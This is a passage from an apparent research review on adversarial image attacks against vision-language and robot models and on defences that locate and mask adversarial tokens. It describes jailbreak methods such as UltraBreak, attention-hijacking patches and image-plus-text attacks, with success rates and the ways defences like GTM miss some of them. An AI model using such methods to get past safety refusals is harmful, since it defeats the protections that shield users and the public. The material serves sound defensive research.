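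*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, a jailbreak attack that restricts this freedom. At each training step, the attack shifts the image by up to 112 pixels, rotates it by up to 15 degrees and rescales it by up to 20%, then places it on a blank background. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels keeps the pattern smooth. The loss rewards answers close in meaning to the target, whereas most earlier attacks required its exact words.

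Cui and colleagues trained one image on Qwen2-VL and tested it on other models with harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The averages cover four of these other models:

| Version of the attack | Qwen2-VL | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text prompt without the image | 10% | 25% |
| Image without the visual constraints | 63% | 30% |
| Image trained to match exact words | 58% | 40% |
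| Full attack | 73% | 58% |

LLaVA-1.6 accounts for most of the 25% in the first row, since it complied with 91% of the requests when given no image. The visual constraints added 10 percentage points on Qwen2-VL but 28 on the other models. Without the constraints, the image's effect apparently depended on details specific to Qwen2-VL.

Random shifts and rotations also produced patterns that resemble text. Cui and colleagues argue that many models recognize such patterns because their training includes reading text in images. Bailey and colleagues' moving patches also contained words. Together, these results support a compact, movable pattern better than the other possibilities, at least for attacks trained at varying positions. But such training excludes solutions that need a fixed position, so we can't infer from it whether an attacker without that constraint would also arrive at a compact,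 movable pattern.

Cui and colleagues didn't measure which image tokens their attack depends on. Zhang and colleagues later reproduced the attack on Qwen2-VL with a similar success rate (71.5%). They stopped most attempts by masking tokens but didn't report where those tokens were. If the masked tokens covered the letter-like shapes, that would support the idea of a compact pattern.

### One patch for several robot models

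Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, trained a single patch on OpenVLA and tested it on other robot models. The patch had its strongest effect on a version of OpenVLA-oft that its developers had fine-tuned on four sets of simulated tasks, reducing the model's success rate on those tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. OpenVLA-oft is derived from OpenVLA, so the result agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that transfer works best between closely related models.

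The attack is designed to concentrate the model's attention on the patch. It compares the attention from the instruction's words to each image token with and without the patch. The loss rewards an increase on the tokens that the patch covers and penalizes an increase elsewhere. During training, the patch appears at random positions, so it has to attract attention wherever it is placed.

This part of the loss made very little difference. In a harder test, where the patch came from a model trained on real robot data, the robot succeeded in 61.5% of trials with the full attack and in 62.5% when Lu and colleagues left out the attention term. With 400 trials per condition, that difference is well within sampling error. The other terms may already draw attention to the patch, or attention may not be what makes the robot fail. A removal test could help separate these explanations, but the paper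 doesn't report one.

Leaving out the terms that push the projected image vectors away from their clean values raised the robot's success rate to 85.75%, so the attack mostly depends on those terms. One of them is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which the attack maximizes. For a given Euclidean length, this favors changes spread over as many components as possible. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4. Lu and colleagues say the term drives "sparse, high-salience shifts", but an L1 norm favors sparse solutions when it is minimized.

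The tests also provide little evidence about how the patch's position affects its success, because Lu and colleagues placed it at a predetermined site for each set of tasks so that it would not cover any objects. The patch might work equally well elsewhere.

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied the internal vectors of two other robot models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, while a universal patch appeared and disappeared during a task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several features switched on and off with the patch.

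"Sparse" here refers to the number of active features, not the number of tokens. Horiba and colleagues averaged the vectors of all input tokens before extracting features, which removed information about location. With 256 tokens, changing one token by 256 units gives the same average as changing every token by 1 unit. Extracting features from each token's vector separately would show whether the patch's signal stays in the tokens it covers or spreads to the rest of the image.

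## What attention and training contribute

Self-attention is the main reason to suspect that the architecture itself makes attacks sparse. A token's contents help determine how much the other tokens take from it, so an attacker who controls one token may be able to increase its weight across the whole image.

### How softmax attention divides weight

At each attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The score of token j for token i is

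zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of components in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values v:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / ∑ₖ exp(zᵢₖ), outputᵢ = ∑ⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose 576 tokens all have the same score, so each gets 1/576 of the attention weight, or 0.17%. If an attacker raises one token's score by 6.36, its exponential grows by a factor of about 578. This is roughly equal to the exponentials of the other 575 tokens combined, so the attacked token now gets about half of the weight.

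Because softmax exponentiates the scores, an attacker gains more attention by concentrating an increase on a few tokens than by spreading it over many. Spreading the same total increase over 58 tokens would raise each score by only 0.11 and their combined share of attention from 10.1% to 11.1%.

However, an L∞ budget doesn't limit the total change, so raising one token's score doesn't reduce how much the attacker can raise another's. Suppose the budget allows each score to rise by at most 2.19. A single token could then reach only 1.5% of the attention weight, while 58 tokens together could reach half. Softmax therefore makes it easy to concentrate attention for an attacker who can change a few tokens a lot, but it doesn't by itself force a whole-image attack to rely on a few tokens.

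Convolutional filters, by contrast, have the same weights for every image after training, so a patch can't increase its own weight in this way.

### Transformers and convolutional networks with the same training

The idea that attention makes small regions dangerous comes from work on image classifiers in 2021 and 2022. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made the most carefully controlled comparison. They trained a vision transformer, DeiT-small, and a convolutional network of similar size, ResNet-50, with exactly the same recipe, and the two had similar accuracy on clean images. DeiT-small divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The attacker could choose any colors for the pixels in one or more squares. Separately, the team damaged random squares with ordinary corruptions that nobody had optimized. The table gives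 the share of correctly classified images that each network then got wrong:

| Squares changed, of 196 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160, ordinary corruption | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 1, adversarial, toward a chosen label | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

The transformer is more robust to random damage but less robust to optimized damage. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to the attention mechanism, which can give little weight to a randomly corrupted square but can be drawn to an optimized one.

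The most likely cause of this vulnerability is global attention, which lets one token gain weight everywhere at once. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into squares and mixes information between all of them, but has no attention. One adversarial square fooled it on 31.36% of images, about as often as ResNet-50, so neither dividing the image into squares nor mixing them globally seems to be enough to cause the vulnerability. The Swin transformer has attention but limits each step to a local window, and it was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

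Gu and colleagues then changed the attention itself, using smoothed attention, which divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the 576-token example with T = 2, an increase of 6.36 shrinks to 3.18, and the token's share of attention drops from 50% to 4%. Smoothing made the transformers more robust to patches with little loss of accuracy on clean images, and it made almost no difference to Swin. This is better evidence than an attention map because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and found the expected effect. An attacker who knew T could still aim for an increase of 12.7, so smoothing makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

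Their gradient measurements are harder to interpret. The adversarial square covers 0.5% of the image. It accounted for 2.21% of the total gradient for the wrong label on DeiT-small, compared with 0.55% on ResNet-50. The square's share of the gradient on the transformer is therefore about four times its share of the image, but nearly 98% of the gradient is elsewhere. Since gradients can miss tokens that matter, these measurements neither contradict the attention explanation nor strongly support it.

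On the transformer, attacks succeeded at similar rates wherever the square was placed, even when the main object was in the center. On ResNet, the center was the most vulnerable part of the image, even when the main object was in a corner.

The same study separates the effect of a patch's position from that of its alignment with the grid, which Bailey and colleagues' moving patches on LLaVA could not do. Patches tested at the position they were optimized for fooled DeiT-tiny on 63.3% of images. A patch optimized for one square still fooled it on about 29% after a shift of exactly 16 pixels, but on only about 2.5% after a shift of one pixel. Alignment therefore matters much more than position, although position has some effect.

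These results may not extend to multimodal models. Botocan and colleagues' 16-pixel block fooled ALIGN on nearly every image, even though ALIGN has a convolutional encoder. Evidently, a convolutional design doesn't guarantee protection against concentrated attacks when the training is different.

### The same number of pixels in one square or many

Larger patches change more pixels and reach more tokens. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated these effects by fixing the number of changed pixels and varying the number of squares they could fall in. The attacker could choose any colors and learned both which pixels to change and how to change them. The test used 2,500 ImageNet images.

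With 0.5% of the pixels, or about 250, the attack can nearly fill one 256-pixel square or place one or two pixels in each of the 196. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack, from 79.53% on clean images for DeiT-S and 76.15% for ResNet-50:

| Squares the attack may use | Average pixels per square | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 63 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
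| 16 | 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 64 | 4 | 2.64% | 0.16% |
| All 196 | 1.3 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

Restricting the attack to one square instead of 16 reduced its success much less on the transformer, DeiT-S, than on the convolutional network, ResNet-50. Success fell from 98% to about 90% of the images that DeiT-S had classified correctly, and from nearly 100% to 68% on ResNet-50.

DeiT-S's accuracy rises slightly between 16 squares and all 196 because the search failed to find the best attack, as also happened with the scattered pixels on ALIGN. The best attack on all 196 leaves accuracy of at most 1.44%. The transformer is therefore about as vulnerable to the spread attack as to the one-square attack.

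With smaller budgets, concentrating the perturbed pixels weakens the attack on the transformer too. When the attack could change 0.3% of the pixels, DeiT-S kept 26.84% accuracy if they were all in one square and 14.02% if they could be anywhere. For ResNet-50, the figures were 30.69% and 0.76%. At 0.05%, or about 25 pixels, DeiT-S's accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% however many squares the attack could use.

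The choice of square hardly mattered for a full-strength patch on DeiT-S. Accuracy was 7.41% when the researchers attacked a random square and 6.25% when they attacked the one that received the most attention on the clean image. It was 11.70% when they attacked the square with the largest gradients, so gradients were a worse guide than chance. Large gradients did identify better targets on ResNet-50, lowering accuracy from 31.57% for a random square to 24.00%. The transformer's architecture therefore lets one token carry an attack, and the attacker can largely choose which one.

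Fu and colleagues used the networks' official pretrained weights, so training differences may explain part of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. But the gap agrees with the matched comparison by Gu and colleagues, which makes an effect of architecture more likely. The two studies disagree about faint patches. In the matched comparison, one square with changes of at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 fooled the small transformer more often than the small convolutional network (11.2% against 2.9%). In the *Patch-Fool* experiments, accuracy fell more on the convolutional network. The studies also differ in how the attacker chose the square, so training isn't the only possible reason for the disagreement.

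### What concentration costs under an L∞ limit

Results from *Patch-Fool* also give a rough estimate of how much larger ε must be when the attack can't use the whole image. A whole-image PGD attack with ε = 0.77 on the 0-to-255 scale left DeiT-S with 11.40% accuracy. An attack on four squares, 2% of the image, left it with 28.33% at ε = 8 and 7.25% at ε = 16. The smaller attack therefore needed an ε between 10 and 21 times as large to do the same damage.

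On ResNet-50, the whole-image attack reduced accuracy to 1.42%. An attack on four squares matched this only at an ε between 32 and 64, which is 42 to 84 times the ε of the whole-image attack. If the gradient were equally strong in all 196 squares, a linear approximation would predict a factor of 196/4 = 49 for either network.

These factors are approximate, because the whole-image attack ran for 20 steps and the four-square attack for 250, and the researchers selected the four squares. But the same mismatch applies to both networks, and concentrating the attack is again less of a disadvantage against the transformer.

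The DeiT-S figure also counts against the strictest form of inherent sparsity. If nearly all the effect of an L∞ attack came from those four squares, restricting the attack to them would require hardly any increase in ε. The attack on 10% of OpenVLA's squares needed no such increase, but it could change a larger share of the image and only had to disrupt a robot's task, so the difference may not come from the architecture.

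The attention maps are consistent with this. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the whole-image attack barely changed the attention between tokens in DeiT-S, whereas the patch changed it greatly. A weak L∞ attack can apparently work without redirecting attention to a few tokens. The attacks in the sliding-window experiment on Qwen2-VL might behave differently, because their limits of 32 and 64 were about 40 to 80 times larger than the limit in that example.

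### Attacks aimed directly at attention

Ordinary attacks may also underuse attention because of how gradients pass through the softmax. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is

∂α/∂z = α(1 − α).

The derivative of a softmax attention weight w with respect to its own logit is w(1 − w). This is about 0.0017 when the weight is 1/576 and 0.25 when the weight is one half, which is 144 times larger. Capturing attention greatly benefits an attack, but the gradient at the start of optimization reflects almost none of that benefit.

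Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured this effect in trained transformers. The gradient of an attention step passes partly through the attention weights and partly through the values. In most layers, the typical gradient through the weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Ordinary gradient attacks therefore mostly change what a token contributes and do little to increase its attention weight.

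The Attention-Fool attack avoids the problem by working on the attention scores before the softmax. It adds a loss term that rewards high scores between the patch's key and the queries of other tokens. A version for classifiers targets only the query of the class token, from which the network makes its prediction.

The team tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner. In networks that take 384 × 384 images, this patch covers exactly one of 576 squares, or 0.17% of the picture. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

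| Attack | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B-384 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 31.2% | 58.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 13.2% | 41.7% |
| PGD with momentum and attention term | 1.9% | 40.6% |

With accuracy down to 1.90%, an attacker can make ViT-B-384 misclassify almost any photograph by altering a single corner square. A weaker attack can badly understate how much altering one token can reduce accuracy. Patch-Fool also includes an attention term, but applies it to the weights after the softmax. In the same comparison, it left ViT-B-384 with 47.8% accuracy, as we would expect if the softmax suppresses the attention term's gradient.

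The difference between the columns must come mainly from training, because ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same basic architecture. According to Gu and colleagues, developers pretrain ViT on additional data, while DeiT relies on heavy data augmentation. The attention term lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on one network and by 1.1 on the other. Softmax attention makes this kind of attack possible, but how well the attack works depends on the learned weights.

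Lovisotto and colleagues examined the matrices that produce queries and keys. The largest singular value of their product measures how strongly a change in a token can affect its attention scores. In the first layer, this value was 0.80 in a randomly initialized network, compared with 60.96 in ViT-B and 175.28 in DeiT-B after training. In a simplified model of attention, larger weights reduced the change that an attacker needed.

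Training thus creates much of the sensitivity that these attacks exploit. Yet DeiT-B is the more robust of the two models despite having the larger singular values in all six reported layers, so this measure doesn't explain why one trained transformer is easier to attack than another.

The most direct evidence of influence through one token comes from DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs. It uses a convolutional network to produce at least 625 tokens, then processes them with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch on less than 0.64% of the image and tried to draw attention to one token in the transformer's first layer, ignoring the final output. In one version of DETR, the detection score (mean average precision) fell from 54.41 to 2.05. An ordinary attack on the output with the same patch lowered it only to 31.76. After a further test, they attributed the effect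 to the targeted token alone.

So one token can be enough to disrupt an entire scene. But the attack's objective specified that token, and disrupting a detector is easier than making a language model write a chosen sentence. When Lu and colleagues added an attention term to their patch for robot models, the term made almost no difference.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

Even without an attacker, some tokens receive a great deal of attention regardless of their content or the user's question. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In a language model, the sink is often the marker at the start of the text. Image tokens can also become sinks inside the language model that receives them.

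Vision encoders show a related phenomenon in register tokens, which have long vectors. These are the tokens that Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed with little effect. Researchers also use "register" for blank tokens that developers add to take over the same role. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) classifies the longest 2% of vectors as outliers, which would be about 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 vectors.

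On clean images, most attention sinks have surprisingly little effect. If adversarial influence nevertheless collected in them, that would be a good explanation for inherent sparsity, because the few influential positions would come from the model and any attack on the image might pass through them.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the image tokens that act as sinks in LLaVA-1.5 are mostly in the background. For a given image, they stay in the same places whichever word the model is processing. Each has extreme values in the same few components as the language model's text sinks. Blocking text tokens from taking information from these image tokens hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly.

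Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, extended this to ten newer models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the average attention. Here are five of the models, each at the layer where its sinks were strongest:

| Model | Language model inside it | Sinks per image | Share of attention to the image |
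| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% |

The two InternVL models share a vision encoder, so the encoder can't explain the difference between 2% and 24%. Zhang, Martin and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether sinks appear. Their result doesn't show whether the language model's design or its training is responsible, and Kang and colleagues leave open how image tokens become sinks during training. Size also matters, since sinks take only 12% of the attention in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

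In every model with strong sinks, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. Editing the keys showed that this direction causes the attention to the sinks. Removing it from the sinks' keys reduced their share of attention to zero. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share to 91–97%, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length.

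Removing the sinks' extra attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points in the four models with strong sinks and ordinary full attention. The effect was small because a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value, and these sinks had very small values. They received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output.

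Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can only attend to nearby tokens, and the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens then become the sinks, but their values are of ordinary size, and removing these sinks changes the model's output noticeably. An attack on this model could therefore work through its sinks.

Even in the other models, sinks may not remain harmless when someone attacks the image. The sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B receive 1,259 times the average attention, so if an attacker could change a sink's value while keeping its key the same, the change would affect the output about 1,259 times as much as an equal change to the value of a token with average attention. The attacker could also try to turn an ordinary token into a sink by moving its key in the right direction. According to *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026), this direction also affects how ordinary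 image and question tokens compete for attention.

The evidence from attacked images is indirect and mixed. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) protects DINOv2, a vision encoder, by adding secret trained tokens to its input. Larger models benefited most in image classification. The paper suggests that attacks exploit the extreme activations found in these models, and that the tokens return those activations to normal. This explanation is a conjecture, and the tokens could help for other reasons.

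*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gives a reason to expect some attacks to work better away from registers, the tokens with long vectors. A small set of neurons creates these tokens, and activating those neurons elsewhere moves the long vectors to chosen positions. Moving them onto misleading text in a picture improved robustness to that text by 43%. A token that becomes a register seems to lose the local information it held, so an attack that depends on this information would work better on other tokens. Pixel perturbations optimized with knowledge of the registers might not have this weakness.

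*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) uses the image to create attention sinks among the words of the model's answer, and exploits those sinks. It is therefore not evidence that the attack works through sinks in the image.

The key edit by Zhang, Martin and colleagues would be a good test of whether an L∞ attack depends on the sinks, because in the four full-attention models it removes the sinks' attention and leaves clean answers almost unchanged. If the attack failed after the edit, it probably depended on the sinks. If it still worked, a removal test could show whether it depended on other tokens. Comparing the positions of the sinks and the critical tokens would be simpler, but a match could be a coincidence when both lie in plain background.

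### Training on captions or on labels

Most vision-language models use an encoder like CLIP's, which is trained contrastively to match each image with its own caption rather than those of other images. An ordinary classifier instead learns to predict one label from a fixed list. Contrastive training could affect sparsity if it made a model depend more on small, meaningful parts of the picture, such as a word or a face.

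*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia et al., 2024) compared CLIP encoders with classifiers of the same architecture. For ViT-B/16, an attack that repeats small sign steps needed a median ε of about 1 on the 0-to-255 scale to fool the classifier and about a quarter of that to fool CLIP. For ResNet-50, the median was twice as large for the classifier as for CLIP.

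This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because CLIP also learned from different and much more data, chooses labels by comparing the image with text, and was less accurate on clean images (66.94% against 84.20% for ViT-B/16). Botocan and colleagues found that single-modality classifiers resist few-pixel attacks better than multimodal models, but their comparison has the same limitation. Both studies also measure how easily an attack succeeds, and a model can be easier to attack without being vulnerable through fewer tokens.

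CLIP's vulnerability to written words is more relevant. Wang, Jia and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class on photographs and found that this hurt CLIP much more than the classifiers. Captions often repeat words that appear in a picture, so contrastive training rewards a model for learning to read them. A few tokens of text may then change the model's answer. This sparsity would come from training, and it fits the text-like patterns in the universal attacks of Bailey and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues. But the ImageNet version of the test printed the name in eight places, so it doesn't show that one small copy is enough.

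Less obvious training choices also affect how vulnerable a model is to concentrated attacks. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network without attention, on CIFAR-10 with different forms of normalization. A one-square attack fooled the network on 51.3% of images with one technique and on 71.1% when they added another, with the architecture otherwise unchanged. Anyone comparing off-the-shelf models can therefore easily mistake an effect of training for one of architecture.

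### Adversarial training against L∞ attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it learns and train it to give the right output anyway. For vision-language models, they often apply this only to the encoder. A method called FARE, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes it, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that an attacked image gets nearly the same vector as the clean one. With f₀ as the original encoder and f as the new one, such training minimizes the worst-case distance

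max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Because the vectors for clean images stay roughly the same, developers can put the new encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

The perturbation limits used in training are small. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP on L∞ attacks with ε = 2 or ε = 4. The resulting protection can extend somewhat beyond those limits. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), LLaVA with the original encoder failed almost completely at ε = 8, while versions with FARE and other fine-tuned encoders kept part of their ability to write captions and answer questions.

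Robustness to L∞ attacks carries over poorly to patches, at least in the small classifiers that Fu and colleagues tested. They trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 against whole-image attacks with ε = 4 and then measured accuracy under both kinds of attack:

| Network and training | Clean | Whole image, ε = 2 | 1 square | 2 squares | 4 squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary | 72.02% | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.12% | 0% |
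| DeiT-Ti, adversarial | 66.35% | 41.83% | 22.48% | 6.25% | 0.72% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 71.78% | 0% | 12.66% | 2.60% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 60.13% | 37.18% | 23.48% | 11.58% | 2.69% |

Training helped against a single square but was almost useless against four, which make up only 2% of the image. This is less surprising given how far a patch can move an image from the original. Changing all 150,528 color values by 4 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1,552, while changing the 768 values in one square by 255 moves it about 7,067, more than four times as far.

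The results also suggest that adversarial training changes which attacks are easiest. Before training, the faint whole-image attack and the four-square patch both almost always succeeded against DeiT-Ti, but afterwards only the patch did. An attacker free to choose a budget would then have a reason to concentrate the perturbation. In that case, pixel and token sparsity would partly result from the defense.

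We can't infer from this that an L∞ attack on a fine-tuned encoder would have sparser influence. Training might remove the few most sensitive routes, leaving the attacker to combine many weak ones, or it might suppress the weak routes everywhere, leaving only a few strong ones. Running the sliding-window and keep-only tests on LLaVA with its original encoder and again with a FARE encoder would help decide between these possibilities, since the architecture and language model would be identical.

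Other results also show that adversarial training gives narrow protection. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with naturally occurring difficult images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes large drops in performance on clean images to short fine-tuning, and instead trains CLIP on attacked images from the start. This preserves more of the model's general ability, but doesn't by itself show whether the protection extends to patches.

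Developers who expect patch attacks can train on patches directly. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* fine-tunes a robot model's encoder with a loss much like FARE's, but with adversarial patches instead of faint whole-image changes. The method restarts the patch from scratch at regular intervals, because an encoder that always saw the same patch could learn to resist only that patch.

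## Defenses that find and remove adversarial tokens

A localization defense finds the tokens or pixels in each incoming image that seem to carry an attack and removes them. Unlike adversarial training, which changes the model's weights before any attack arrives, it leaves the weights unchanged. It only works if the attack depends on tokens or pixels that the defense can find, and if the model can still answer correctly without them.

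### Gradient Token Masking step by step

Zhang and colleagues call the defense that they built on their sliding-window experiment Gradient Token Masking (GTM). It processes each image and prompt in five steps:

1. The encoder and projector turn the image into its usual tokens.
2. The language model reads these tokens and the prompt in one forward pass, which ends at h₁, the last-layer vector from which it would predict the first word.
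3. One backward pass gives every image token the score described earlier, which measures how strongly the token affects the length of h₁.
4. GTM replaces the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores with zeros.
5. The model writes its answer from the altered set of tokens.

In LLaVA-1.5, 5% is about 29 of the 576 tokens. Larger masks stopped few additional attacks and did more harm to ordinary answers. The procedure raises the average response time only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, and it doesn't require knowing the attacker's target sentence. But GTM doesn't check whether there is an attack, so it also masks 5% of the tokens in harmless images.

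### Why the first word can mislead

Ranking tokens by the gradient of the first word can fail when the model would begin with the same word without the attack. The ranking shows which image tokens make the model prefer, say, "I" to "The", but the attack may only affect what comes after "I". The gradient for a word with probability p also contains the factor 1 − p, so it is tiny when the model is nearly certain of that word. This doesn't change the ranking, because the factor shrinks every token's score equally.

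Zhang and colleagues prove that in this situation the gradient on the attacked image equals the gradient on the clean image plus an error proportional to how far the attack moved the image tokens. They conclude that the gradient contains almost no information about the attack. This doesn't quite follow, because the clean gradient is close to zero, so the error term could be just as large and still identify the adversarial tokens.

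The experiments suggest a partial failure. In the test with matching first words described earlier, 24.55% of attacks got past GTM. The rates are consistent with 110 attempts, so GTM stopped only about seven more attacks than the first-word gradient did. GTM's advantage is more convincing in a larger test on the AdvBench requests, which used the UltraBreak jailbreak and JPS, an attack that combines a perturbed image with text that steers the reply. GTM let through 7.88% of UltraBreak attempts, compared with 13.08% for the first-word gradient. For JPS, the rates were 20.19% and 31.54%. The first-word gradient therefore also stopped most of these attacks.

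### What the theorem proves

The theorem behind GTM states that its scores rank image tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's whole sentence. The proof first sets aside the opening word, whose gradient is close to zero. For the later words, it assumes that the image affects them mainly through h₁. Token j then affects the loss by

g · (change in h₁ caused by token j),

where g is the direction in which moving h₁ changes the loss on the later words fastest. The last assumption is that g points along h₁ itself. Moving a vector along its own direction changes only its length, so the effect on the loss becomes proportional to the effect on the length of h₁, which is what the score measures.

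A two-component example shows why the last assumption matters. Suppose h₁ is (10, 0), one token shifts it by (0.1, 0), and another shifts it by (0, 0.5). The first shift changes the length by 0.1 and the second by only about 0.01, so GTM ranks the first token much higher. If the attacker's later words depend on the second component, this ranking is backwards. Zhang and colleagues assume the alignment and report no measurement of it.

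The assumption that the image acts through h₁ is also doubtful. In a standard transformer language model, the last-layer vector at one position is used only to choose the next word. Later words get information about the image through earlier layers, where they can attend to the image tokens directly. So h₁ may correlate with whatever drives the later words, but it affects them only by determining the first word. The support for the score therefore comes from the experiments.

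Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not show whether attacks are sparse, because it concerns the order of the tokens, not how much influence the top ones have. In the even attack on 100 tokens described earlier, every token has the same gradient. The theorem could still hold, but the top 5% of tokens would have only 5% of the influence.

### Results against attackers who ignore the defense

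Zhang and colleagues tested GTM mainly on attacks that other researchers had designed without it in mind. The VMA rows average five goals, which include leaking private information and making the model refuse to answer:

| Attack | Success without defense | Success with GTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VMA on Qwen2-VL | 90.54% | 0% |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5 | 99.64% | 1.27% |
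| Fixed sentence, L∞, ε = 64 | 100% | 5.45% |
| Fixed sentence, moving 320-pixel patch | 48.18% | 13.64% |
| UltraBreak on AdvBench | 71.54% | 7.88% |
| JPS on AdvBench | 97.69% | 20.19% |
| UMK | 98.18% | 24.55% |
| BAP | 30.91% | 20.91% |

GTM is weakest against JPS, UMK and BAP, which alter the text as well as the image. Masking image tokens leaves the altered text in place, and about two thirds of the successful BAP attacks still worked. Another defense, CIDER, stopped every UMK attack but did nothing against BAP. GTM was also less effective against the moving patch, even though that attack leaves the text alone. More than a quarter of successful moving-patch attacks still worked after masking, compared with about 5% for the L∞ attack in the table.

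The low rates show that GTM works against these attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it works by finding the right tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole image and uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean version. DiffPure doesn't locate the perturbation, yet it reduced the rate to 0% for every VMA and image-hijack attack they tried, including the moving patches. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise found that random transformations of the image raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. Many of these attacks are evidently fragile, and if almost any disturbance defeats a perturbation, removing 29 tokens will defeat it whether or not they are the right ones.

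DiffPure damages ordinary images much more than GTM does, especially images with text. When asked for the total price of two pictured bottles of wine, the model answered $233.98 after DiffPure and the correct $249.98 after GTM. But GTM also lowers performance. Zhang and colleagues report in their appendix that Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, fell from 62.3 to 56.8 with GTM, a loss of about 9%, although they write that GTM causes "virtually no performance degradation" on the test. Most images contain no attack, so this loss would mostly affect ordinary users.

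### Choosing tokens by their relation to refusal

SafePTR, from Chen, Lyu and colleagues, removes the tokens whose vectors lie farthest from a safety instruction. It removes the most distant 10% of the image tokens and, separately, the most distant tokens of the user's text, but only in two layers of the language model (layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5). SafePTR also runs the same layers with nothing removed, then uses the vectors from that run to fill the gaps. The rationale is that jailbreaks take effect in these two layers, while later layers need all the tokens to answer well.

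An ablation on LLaVA-1.5 separates the two stages. The first two columns of figures show attack success, and the last shows the MM-Vet score, where higher is better:

| Version | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 |
| Removal only | 3.8% | 3.1% | 24.5 |
| Removal and restoration | 1.6% | 1.3% | 32.3 |

Restoring the tokens more than makes up for the loss in ordinary performance. DeepSeek-VL2's overall MM-Vet score also rose, but its score for reading text fell from 56.7 to 49.9.

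SafePTR has to remove this large a share of the tokens because, as described earlier, most of the successful jailbreaks survived the removal of 2.5%. That result also helps rule out the safety instruction as the main cause of the refusals. The instruction passes through the model with the user's input and could encourage refusals by itself, but if it were the main cause, most jailbreaks would have failed even when too few tokens were removed.

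Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, adjust how much each image token counts. Their method, DTR, first needs a refusal direction d. This is the model's average internal vector for 32 harmless requests minus its average for 32 harmful ones. For a new image and prompt, DTR gives every image token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and uses a few gradient steps to minimize

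(v · d) / ‖d‖ + λ‖v − v₀‖.

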